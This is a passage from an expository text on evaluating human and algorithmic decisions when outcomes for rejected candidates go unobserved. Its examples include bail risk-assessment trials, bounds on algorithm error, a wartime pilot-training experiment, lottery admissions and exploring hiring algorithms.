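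Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while reducing racial disparities in detention. Their simulations assume that the court would follow the algorithm. Courts usually give judges a recommendation and let them decide, and a good prediction is of little use if judges ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

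### Measuring a difference between two unknown error rates

The direct way to test whether advice helps is to provide it in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an experiment identifies the exact difference in error rates between decisions with and without advice, even though neither error rate is identified on its own.

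Suppose a firm randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Its interviewers decide without an algorithm in one group and see an algorithm's recommendation in the other.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and succeed | 510 | 565 | +55 |
| Accepted and fail (wrong acceptances) | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Rejected, but would have succeeded (wrong rejections) | g − 510 | g − 565 | −55 |

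Here g is the number of applicants in each arm who would succeed if hired. The firm doesn't know g, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms on average, so it cancels when the firm subtracts one arm's wrong rejections from the other's. Interviewers with advice wrongly reject 55 fewer people and wrongly accept 5 fewer, so they make 60 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants.

The firm still knows little about how good its interviewers are. From the table, g could be anything from 565 to 910. The interviewers might therefore make between 145 and 490 errors without advice, and between 85 and 430 with it. Whatever the value of g, they make 60 fewer errors with advice.

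The calculation becomes more interesting when one type of error rises and the other falls. Let l be the cost of a wrong rejection relative to a wrong acceptance. The change in total cost, measured in wrong acceptances, is

(change in accepted candidates who fail) − l × (change in accepted candidates who succeed).

In the example, the change is −5 − 55l, so advice helps for any positive l. If the interviewers with advice had accepted 120 people who failed, rather than 85, the change would be 30 − 55l, and advice would help only if l were above about 0.55.

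In a commentary on the study, D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that the same result follows from the two numbers used in contraction, the acceptance rate and the failure rate among all candidates. The change in cost is

(1 + l) × (change in failures) − l × (change in acceptances).

With 5 fewer failures and 50 more acceptances, this again gives −5 − 55l. Organisations that already record these two rates therefore need no new data, but they have to choose l. D'Amour points out that the two kinds of error may harm different people. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, while a wrong rejection mainly hurts the applicant, who has no say in the lender's choice of l.

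The method also works for two human decision-makers who receive cases at random. In the invented court, the lenient judge releases 195 more compliers per 2,000 defendants than the middle judge, but also 105 more people who commit misconduct. Her decisions are better if a wrong detention is more than 0.54 times as bad as a wrong release.

A firm concerned about bias can do the subtraction separately for each group. Suppose each arm has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. With advice, the number of accepted applicants who succeed rises from 310 to 330 in A and from 200 to 235 in B. The advice therefore prevents 20 wrong rejections in A and 35 in B, so it helps B more. To learn whether its interviewers wrongly rejected more people from B than from A without advice, the firm would need to know g for each group.

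### What the experiment has to get right

Ben-Michael and colleagues make no assumptions about how people reach their decisions, so interviewers can use any unrecorded information. But they do assume that advice affects candidates' outcomes only through the decision to accept them. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and that changed how the defendant behaved, or if high scorers were given better mentors, as in the earlier example.

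The advice in one case must not affect the decisions in others. If interviewers apply what they learn from recommendations to applicants who don't have one, the two arms will become more alike and the estimated effect will be too small. A fixed number of jobs creates a similar problem, because if advice leads the firm to hire more people from one arm, there will be fewer places for the other.

The estimated reduction of 60 errors is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 applicants in each arm, its standard error is about 29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 117. A firm would need larger arms to detect a smaller improvement.

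### A trial of advice to judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrest, the court chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A formula turned these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers used interim data on 1,891 arrests and included only first arrests, partly to limit the influence of one case on another.

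| | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation somewhat more often when the judge had seen it, but the judge imposed cash bail about as often with the recommendation as without it. The advice had no statistically significant effect on the overall error rate, on unnecessary cash bail or on signature bonds followed by a new crime. This was also true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

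These results don't show that risk assessments can never help judges. They come from one county and about 40% of the cases in the trial. Cash bail and signature bonds also differed less than detention and release do, since some people paid cash bail and went home, while other authorities kept some people with signature bonds in jail. And the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after a signature bond, even if they would also have committed one after paying bail.

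The researchers also looked for types of cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found showed it only when the risk scores for missed court dates and new crimes were fairly high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would reduce the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

### An algorithm that has never made live decisions

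The experiment can't give an exact result for an algorithm that makes decisions alone, because no arm of the trial works that way. But the analyst can run the algorithm on old cases and see where it disagrees with the people who decided them. D'Amour encountered the problem of missing outcomes as a graduate student while advising a microlending company. The company's records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that the officers approved and the model would have refused, but there was no repayment to observe when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

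Only these cases create uncertainty. Suppose a human rejects a candidate whom the algorithm would accept. If the candidate would have succeeded, the human made an error that costs l and the algorithm made none. If the candidate would have failed, the algorithm made an error that costs 1 and the human made none. The difference between the two possibilities is 1 + l. With one comparison system and no recorded traits, the range for the difference in average cost therefore has a width of

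(1 + l) × P(human rejects and algorithm accepts).

This is also a worst-case bound, but it can be much narrower than the earlier ones, which depended on everyone the firm had rejected.

Suppose the algorithm would accept 620 of the 1,000 applicants in each arm of the firm's trial. The arms differ only in how many of those 620 have known outcomes.

| Applicants the algorithm would accept | Without advice | With advice |
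|---|---|---|
| Interviewers accepted, and they succeeded | 450 | 490 |
| Interviewers accepted, and they failed | 50 | 35 |
| Interviewers rejected | 120 | 95 |

Based on the first arm alone, we can say that between 50 and 170 of the 620 would fail. If both kinds of error count equally, the algorithm would make between 100 fewer and 140 more errors than interviewers without advice. This range is 240 wide, twice the width of the range for failures.

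The second arm narrows the range. Because the firm assigned applicants at random, the 620 in one arm should be about as able as the 620 in the other. The second arm shows that at least 490 of the 620 would succeed, and the first shows that at least 50 would fail. That leaves 80 applicants whose outcomes are uncertain instead of 120, so the algorithm would make between 100 fewer errors and 60 more. The firm still doesn't know which procedure is better, but the possible harm from switching to the algorithm has fallen by more than half.

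Combining the arms in this way is safe because nobody can both succeed and fail. Adding the 450 successes in the first arm to the 490 in the second would be wrong, because many of the same kinds of people would have been accepted in both. Nobody knows how many, since no applicant went through both procedures. D'Amour notes that the combined range is narrower than one based only on the more lenient system, as in contraction. Here, the arm with advice accepts more applicants, but its range alone is 190 wide, compared with 160 for both arms combined. Recorded traits can narrow the range further, because the analyst can choose the more informative arm for each type of applicant.

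Such a range can still be enough to compare two procedures, as the Dane County data show. Without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and cash bail to only 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. If, for example, 70% of the 195 committed no new crime, following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 137 people whom the judge had spared. It could have spared at most 89 others, so it would have caused more unnecessary cash bail overall, whatever the missing outcomes were.

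The researchers reached this conclusion from the actual outcomes, allowing for sampling error. They could not always tell which system did less harm overall, because the PSA's harshness might also have prevented some crimes. For new crimes, the judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone if unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The threshold for violent crimes is probably so low because only 5% of cases led to a new one, so few people needed to be stopped. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was never clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

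The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model, by giving it the same information as the PSA and asking for a recommendation in each case. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. But the method requires only a model's recommendations, so anyone could test a newer model on the same 1,891 cases without letting it decide any of them.

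If a range includes both gains and losses, an organisation can still use the algorithm selectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest replacing the human decision only in types of cases where the algorithm would do better even if the missing outcomes were the worst possible. In Dane County, this again meant following the PSA only for people with several high risk ratings, and the guaranteed improvement was only 0.4 percentage points. The rule is deliberately cautious, so an organisation that wanted to limit its regret over missed improvements, as in the earlier minimax regret example, might use the algorithm more often.

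### When an algorithm can be shown to be improvable

A regulator may want to know whether any better alternative to a firm's existing algorithm exists, rather than how two particular procedures compare. Under US employment law, a selection procedure that disadvantages a group can be unlawful if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Liu and colleagues show how to prove, even when some outcomes are missing, that such an alternative exists.

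They measure accuracy by the error rate within each group, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and no less fair, and better in at least one of these respects. This fairness measure makes the problem much easier, because the acceptance gap doesn't depend on how anyone would have performed. But, as with the raw gap in release rates, a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer.

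In this test, the analyst assumes that the existing algorithm's decision was correct wherever an outcome is missing. She records a success if the algorithm would accept the candidate and a failure if it would reject them. No other way of filling in the missing outcomes would make the existing algorithm harder to beat, because an alternative that makes the same decision does equally well on that candidate whatever the outcome, and one that makes a different decision is counted as wrong.

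Suppose a firm's algorithm accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. The algorithm rejects everyone without a degree, but interviewers sometimes overrule it for applicants with relevant experience.

| Experienced applicants without a degree | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 120 |
| Hired and succeeded | 70 | 75 |
| Hired and failed | 10 | 15 |
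| Rejected, counted as failures | 20 | 30 |

Even if all 50 rejected applicants would have failed, accepting everyone in the table would be right for 70 people and wrong for 30 in group A, and right for 75 and wrong for 45 in group B. The new rule would therefore make at least 40 fewer errors in A and 30 fewer in B. It would also reduce the gap in acceptance rates from 10 percentage points to 8. The firm's algorithm is improvable whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

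Liu and colleagues prove that this reasoning works in general. If some alternative beats the existing algorithm even when the analyst fills in the missing outcomes in the existing algorithm's favour, a single alternative exists that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their procedure finds the alternative with the largest guaranteed accuracy gain for both groups. If no alternative beats the existing algorithm in this test, it cannot be improved under at least one possible set of missing outcomes.

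The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes when both kinds of error count equally. It also requires both recorded successes and recorded failures for every kind of candidate. The work is still preliminary. It shows what could be proved with unlimited data, and Liu and colleagues are developing the statistical methods needed to apply the test to a finite sample.

An algorithm can pass the test without being good. Consider an algorithm that rejects everyone who applies to the firm with 1,000 applicants and 300 hires. Since 240 of those hires succeeded, the algorithm is wrong about at least 240 people. If all 700 rejected applicants would have failed, it makes exactly 240 errors, while hiring only experienced applicants would produce 280 and hiring everyone would produce 760. With experience as the only recorded trait, the firm therefore couldn't prove that any rule was more accurate than hiring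 nobody, even though 90% of its experienced hires succeeded. It hired too few experienced or inexperienced applicants to rule out that most of each group would have failed.

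## Observing how rejected candidates would have done

A firm can resolve much of this uncertainty by hiring some of the people it would normally reject. Of the 400 rejected applicants from group B in the earlier example, 20% would have succeeded if the pool was weaker and 35% if the evaluator was harsh. Suppose the firm hires 96 of them at random and 34 succeed. It would then estimate that k, the number of strong applicants the evaluator marked down, is about 100, with a margin of error of about 65. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a fair evaluator, which the firm could not do from its ordinary records.

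### Pilots trained whatever their test scores

During the Second World War, men who applied to the US Army Air Forces for flying training first took a qualifying examination, and between a quarter and a half of them failed. Those who passed took a long series of written and apparatus tests, which psychologists combined into a pilot score from 1 to 9. The air force began to turn away low scorers in December 1942, and by the end of 1944 about 70% of the men who took these tests scored too low for any aircrew job. As DuBois explained in *The Classification Program* (1947), turning low scorers away made it impossible to learn how they would have done. The psychologists could correct for the missing results statistically, but they wanted to check the assumptions behind the corrections, and they thought real results would be more convincing to laymen.

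John Flanagan, who ran the programme, proposed training a group of men regardless of their scores. He recalls in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) that some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in procedures that seemed to be working. Others wanted to leave such research for peacetime. The psychologists replied that they couldn't improve the tests without checking them, and the air force approved the experiment in June 1943.

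About 40 recruiting boards across the country received quotas. They offered applicants a quicker route into flying that skipped a preliminary college course, and accepted anyone aged 18 to 27 who signed up for it, passed the physical examination and had no criminal record. This produced 1,311 recruits, and 1,143 of them began pilot training. About 42% of the recruits had failed the qualifying examination. The flying schools trained all the recruits alongside everyone else, and the air force left their scores out of their service records. Instructors therefore couldn't favour high scorers the way a firm does when it gives them the best mentors.

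| Pilot score | Began training | Graduated | Share who graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7–9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

None of the 150 men with the lowest score graduated. The qualifying examination was also useful, though less so. Of the recruits who had failed it, 9% became pilots, compared with 28% of those who had passed.

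Suppose the air force had accepted only men who scored 7 or more. It would have seen 57% of them graduate, and the worst-case bounds on the graduation rate of all 1,143 men would have been 10% and 92%. In the experiment, the true rate was 23%, because only 16% of the men below that cutoff graduated. A cutoff of 7 would have avoided a great deal of wasted training, but it would also have rejected 152 of the 265 men who graduated, more than half.

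The experiment also showed that a test's apparent value depends on who takes it. The pilot score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in early training among all the men, but about 0.59 among those who had passed the qualifying examination. The correlations for individual tests fell more if the tests measured much the same thing as the examination.

| Test | Correlation with qualifying examination | Correlation with success, all men | Correlation with success, men who passed the examination |
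|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Rudder control | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If scores are normally distributed, the standard formulas for range restriction predict correlations of about 0.34, 0.19 and 0.37 in the last column. These predictions match the pattern here but slightly overestimate the losses. Because selection was fairly mild, the experiment doesn't show that the formulas would work as well for an employer that hires one applicant in ten.

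The psychologists also investigated the cases they had got most wrong: 15 men with scores of 8 or 9 who failed, and 16 with scores of 2 or 3 who graduated. The low scorers had been extremely keen to fly, which the tests didn't measure. Relying more on interviews would probably not have helped. Doctors had interviewed all these men to judge their temperament, and Flanagan reports that they gave an unsatisfactory rating to only one of the high scorers who failed and to four of the low scorers who succeeded.

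The experiment did not examine bias between groups. DuBois reports separately on Black pilots, whom the air force trained at Tuskegee and admitted with lower scores than white trainees because it had trouble filling its quotas. The pilot score predicted their success less well than that of white trainees in the same classes, and a different weighting of the same tests seemed to work better, although the sample was small. A weaker correlation doesn't show whether the scores underrated or overrated Black applicants. To learn that, the psychologists would have had to compare the graduation rates of Black and white trainees with equal scores, and to be sure that instructors judged them alike.

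### Accidental admissions and lotteries

Circumstances sometimes force organisations to accept people they have already rejected. In 1979, the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had chosen its class of 150 when the state legislature required it to take 50 more students. Most of the better-ranked applicants had gone elsewhere by then, so the school had to choose from near the bottom of the 800 or so people it had interviewed. Richard DeVaul and colleagues compared the two groups in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (1987) and found no meaningful difference in drop-out rates, in preclinical or clinical work, or in the first year of practice after graduation.

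This is good evidence that the school's ranking of its interviewees was worth little, but not that the school could have admitted any applicant. All 50 had done well enough on paper to get an interview, and the two groups had differed more in the impression they made on interviewers than in their academic records. The comparison is also fairly imprecise. If about 90% of students graduate, the difference in graduation rates between a group of 150 and a group of 50 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

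The late offers in Texas were unusual because they went so far down the ranking. Most people who get in late are next in line on a waiting list, so their results would help with a marginal outcome test but would reveal almost nothing about applicants far below the bar. Late offers, including those in Texas, also go to people whom nobody else wanted, and these people may be weaker than others with the same score.

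A lottery avoids both problems. For decades, the Netherlands allocated medical school places by a lottery that gave applicants with better school grades a better chance. Since each applicant's chance was known, an analyst can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate how all of them would have done. The estimate doesn't cover people without the required school qualifications, who couldn't enter the lottery.

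Dutch schools later began to choose some of their students themselves, but applicants they rejected could still win a place in the lottery, so researchers could see how some rejected applicants did. Louise Urlings-Strop and colleagues reported in *Selection of Medical Students* (2009) that students chosen by the school in Rotterdam were less than half as likely to drop out as those admitted by lottery, though their grades were similar. Selection may have worked there, unlike the Texas interviews. But part of the difference could be due to motivation, because applicants had to volunteer for a demanding selection procedure and some of the lottery students had not done so.

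### Following the rejected elsewhere

An organisation can sometimes learn how the candidates it rejected did later. Journals can do this because a rejected paper usually appears somewhere else and collects citations there. *What Do Editors Maximize?* (David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, 2020) matched about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals with their later citations, whether or not the journal had accepted them. Referees' recommendations predicted citations well. But among papers with the same recommendations, those by authors with a longer publication record received many more citations. Referees may have held established authors to a higher standard, or other economists may cite these authors more than their work deserves.

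The main difficulty is that rejection can change the outcome. Suppose a journal's accepted papers average 60 citations and its rejected ones 30. If publication there adds 20 citations through prestige, the rejected papers would have averaged 50 had the journal accepted them, and the gap due to quality is only 10 citations. Rejection can also improve the outcome, since an author might use the referees' comments to revise a rejected paper, which then does better than the version the editor saw would have. Card and DellaVigna allowed for a direct effect of publication by using differences in leniency between editors, so their estimates again depend on the assumptions that such methods require.

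A firm that looked up its rejected applicants a few years later would run into the same trouble. Success in another job is not the same as success at this firm. If other employers share the firm's prejudices, the applicants it wrongly rejected may also have ended up in worse jobs than they deserved, which would seem to confirm the firm's judgment.

Financial assets are easier to follow because they have a price whether or not a particular investor buys them. In *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Kamat (2026) tracked the prices of newly launched crypto tokens that an automated trading system had rejected. Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the system rejected 457 tokens, many of them more than once, for a total of 2,997 rejections.

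Even here, only 49% of the rejections had a matching record of later prices, and this share ranged from 33% to 72% among the system's seven reasons for rejecting a token. In October 2026, Kamat issued a correction that explained the gaps. About a quarter of the rejections had happened before the tracker recorded its first price. After that, whenever the system rejected the same token again, the tracker stopped following the earlier rejection. Comparing the seven reasons using only the matched cases would therefore introduce a new selection problem.

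The later price also doesn't show exactly how much profit the system gave up. A large order for a thinly traded token would have pushed the price up, and the system might not have been able to buy or sell at the recorded price. Kamat therefore claims only to measure how the price moved after rejection. The difference would hardly matter for a small purchase in a busy market, so this is one of the few settings where an organisation can easily find out whether its rejections were right.

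### How many to accept at random

Most employers and lenders can't observe the outcome they care about unless they accept someone. If a firm accepts n rejected candidates at random and a share p of them succeed, the 95% margin of error around p is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, so a firm that wants a margin of at most m needs

n = 0.96/m².

The table applies this to the firm that rejected 700 (70%) of its 1,000 applicants. Without any such hires, the success rate of all applicants could be anywhere from 24% to 94%.

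| Accepted at random | Margin on the success rate of the rejected | Margin on the success rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | ±14 points |
| 96 | ±10 points | ±7 points |
| 384 | ±5 points | ±3.5 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people. The size of the pool makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. Since this firm has only 700 rejected applicants, about 85 random hires would be enough for a margin of 10 points, and about 250 for a margin of 5.

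Comparing two groups takes more people, because both estimates contain error. To measure the difference in success rates between the rejected applicants of A and B to within 10 percentage points, the firm would need about 192 from each group. Suppose a harsh evaluator had left a success rate of 35% among B's rejected applicants, compared with 20% among A's. If the firm wanted only to detect that difference, about 135 from each group would give it an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

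The firm can give some rejected candidates a better chance of being hired than others. Suppose 200 of the rejected were close to the bar and 500 were well below it. The firm hires one in five of the first group (40 people) and one in 25 of the second (20 people). If 20 hires from the first group and 4 from the second succeed, an estimated 20 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 200 of the rejected would have succeeded, or 29%. Adding the 240 successes among the ordinary hires gives an overall success rate of 44%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 60 extra hires have narrowed the range for the overall success rate from 70 points to about 19.

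The firm should draw lots before it sends out rejections, because a month later the best of the rejected candidates may have found other jobs. It should record each person's chance of selection, which it needs to calculate the weights. It should also keep supervisors from knowing which recruits got in by lot, as the air force did.

### Learning while deciding

A single random sample goes out of date as applicants and jobs change. An organisation that makes decisions continually can instead treat each acceptance as a chance to both profit and learn. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out how to balance the two in the simplest case, where all candidates look alike and their success rate is unknown.

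Let p be the current estimate of that share and c the success rate at which accepting someone breaks even. If we scale the gains and losses so that a success brings 1 − c and a failure costs c, the expected immediate gain from accepting a candidate is p − c. The value of the best policy is then

V = max{0, p − c + d[p × V after a success + (1 − p) × V after a failure]},

where d is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the future. The term in square brackets is the value of deciding later with one more outcome to go on. It can make acceptance worthwhile even when p is below c.

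The firm in the earlier example gains £30,000 from a successful hire and loses £20,000 from a failed one, so it breaks even at a success rate of 40%. If it has hired three applicants from an unfamiliar training course and one succeeded, it estimates the course's success rate at 33% and expects to lose about £3,300 on the next hire. But there is a one-in-three chance that this hire succeeds, which would raise the estimate to two in four and give each later hire from the course an expected gain of £5,000. If the hire fails, the firm can stop hiring from the course. Ignoring discounting, the experiment pays for itself if the firm expects more than two further applicants from the course after this one.

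Now suppose the firm has already tried 30 people from the course and 10 succeeded. The estimate is still 33%, but another success would raise it only to 35%, too little to change the firm's decision. One more trial would waste money, and only a long series of trials could be worth the cost. Wei proved that this pattern is general. The best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, until the bar reaches c.

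Such a policy can still go wrong. If half of the applicants from the course would succeed, a firm that gives up after one more failure has an even chance of abandoning them, and it will never discover the mistake because it will see no more outcomes. When Wei dropped the discounting and maximised the average gain over an unlimited future, the best policies always left candidates some chance of acceptance. These results assume that no recorded traits distinguish the candidates, so they are more useful as a guide to the form of a good policy than as a rule a firm could apply directly.

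Organisations often explore less than this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan observe that nobody wants to make what looks like an inferior choice to inform others. A recruiter searching a hiring platform wants to see the candidates who look best so far, so a candidate whom the first few recruiters happened to skip may disappear from the results. In their simulations, firms with separate sources of information made different mistakes, so they identified the best candidates more reliably than firms that all relied on the same limited source. One shared algorithm did about as well when it pooled all the separate firms' information. Hedden and Raghavan also cite research in which small amounts of randomness, or differences in taste, produced enough exploration without anyone planning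 it.

### Evidence from résumé screening

Inconsistent recruiters may provide this kind of exploration by accident. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, modelled an algorithm that learns from past human decisions and their outcomes. If recruiters nearly always reject a certain kind of applicant, the algorithm has nothing to learn from and will repeat or worsen their bias. If they are erratic, some of those applicants get through, and the algorithm can learn that they do well. Suppose 200 people apply without a degree. A recruiter who rejects all of them leaves no outcomes, while one who accepts 10% on a whim leaves 20. The second recruiter is no fairer to most of the applicants, but an algorithm can use her records to correct her bias, provided that the people she accepts are typical of the rest.

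Cowgill tested an algorithm in a field experiment at a large technology company. Candidates whom the algorithm favoured but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely than the screeners' choices to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept an offer if they got one. Interviewers didn't know who had selected each candidate. Because the company interviewed these candidates, the result doesn't depend on assumptions about missing outcomes.

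In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared two algorithms for choosing whom to invite to a first interview, using applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both algorithms predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The ordinary one picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other explored deliberately, adding a bonus for uncertainty and picking those with the highest plausible chance of being hired if interviewed, a method called an upper confidence bound.

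Suppose 30% of interviews lead to a hire for each of two kinds of applicant. The firm has interviewed 500 of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the standard errors of the hire rates are about 2 and 10 percentage points. Adding a bonus of two standard errors gives the first kind a score of 34% and the second 50%, so the firm interviews more of the second kind, which it knows less about. If it has hired only 15 of them after 100 interviews in all, their score drops to about 22%, and the firm goes back to the first kind.

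| Selection by | Share of those selected who would be hired | Share of those selected who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one, but both did far better than the recruiters. It also selected almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the ordinary algorithm. It favoured applicants unlike those the firm usually interviewed, and many of these were Black or Hispanic. Li and colleagues had not designed it to increase diversity.

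Neither algorithm made any real decisions, however. The researchers estimated the hiring rates in the table by weighting applicants whom the firm had interviewed, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. That assumption is more believable here than in most settings, because the recruiters saw little beyond the résumé and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. The screeners therefore don't seem to have had useful information that the data lacked. But the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the firm had interviewed, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an algorithm explored among people whom recruiters never accept.

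Being hired is also an imperfect measure of doing the job well. If the firm's later interviewers were biased against some group, the algorithm would learn their bias from the hiring outcomes. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of hires, and both algorithms' scores appeared more closely related to these than scores from a model of the recruiters' choices. However, exploring at this stage risks little, because a wasted interview takes an hour or two, while a bad hire can cost a year's salary.

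### Cost, harm and fairness

Exploration can be expensive at later stages. If 20% of the rejected applicants would succeed, the firm that breaks even at a 40% success rate can expect to lose £10,000 on each one it hires at random, or £960,000 on 96 of them. In lending, the unscreened loans in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues led to about 530 more defaults than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

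One way to limit the cost is to accept people at random only near the bar. Applicants with a 38% chance of success cost the firm £1,000 each on average, so 96 of them would cost £96,000. Better information about these applicants is also the most likely to change a decision, since the firm might well move its bar by a few points but is unlikely to start hiring from the bottom of the list. But a firm that suspects its evaluator of scoring strong candidates far too low has to sample further below the bar. In the earlier example, the harsh evaluator gave strong applicants from group B the same 50 points as the weakest, so a sample of applicants with 65 points would have missed them all.

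The firm can also make each trial smaller. It could pay rejected applicants for a day of sample work or offer some of them a three-month contract. A lender could start with a loan of £100. Smaller trials reduce the loss from each failure, so the organisation can try more people from further down the ranking. But a small trial measures a slightly different outcome. For example, borrowers may repay £100 to qualify for a larger loan and then default on £10,000.

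A candidate's failure may harm other people. Flanagan reports that the pilots in the wartime experiment had 20 aircraft accidents during training. Men with scores of 7 or more had 5, or about 4 for every 100 who graduated, and men with lower scores had 15, or about 10 for every 100. All four fatal accidents involved men in the lower group. This could be chance, since all four would have fallen in that group about one time in nine if every graduate had faced the same risk. The four men had scores between 4 and 6, so some of them might have got in under the ordinary rules. Still, an organisation that plans such an experiment has to expect some harm that its usual selection would have prevented. The candidates may suffer too, since a student can lose years on a course she was unlikely to pass, and a borrower who defaults will find it harder to borrow again.

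Random acceptance may also seem unfair to a better-qualified candidate who loses a place to someone chosen by lot. This objection is strongest when the candidates' qualifications clearly differ. Near the bar they usually don't, because the noise in most scores is larger than the gap between the last person accepted and the first rejected, and a lottery at least gives both a chance. The firm could also add places for the people it chooses at random, so that nobody loses a job to them.

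The philosopher Kathleen Creel goes further and argues that firms should randomise for fairness, because similar algorithms may otherwise reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one. That is a fair answer to the claim that randomisation reduces exclusion overall, but it doesn't affect the case for randomising to learn. A firm that discovers it has been underrating group B can stop doing so, which benefits every later applicant from B.

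Some organisations should not accept people at random. A court can't release defendants at random if it has good reason to think they will seriously hurt someone, and it can't randomly detain people it would otherwise release, because they have a right to a decision on the facts of their own case. A hospital can't let someone who failed a surgical exam operate to find out whether the exam was right. In many countries, lenders must check whether borrowers can afford a loan and refuse those who fail the check. A simulator or supervised practice can sometimes replace the real task, as it can for surgeons and pilots. There is no such substitute for releasing a defendant, so courts have to rely on existing differences in how judges decide similar cases.
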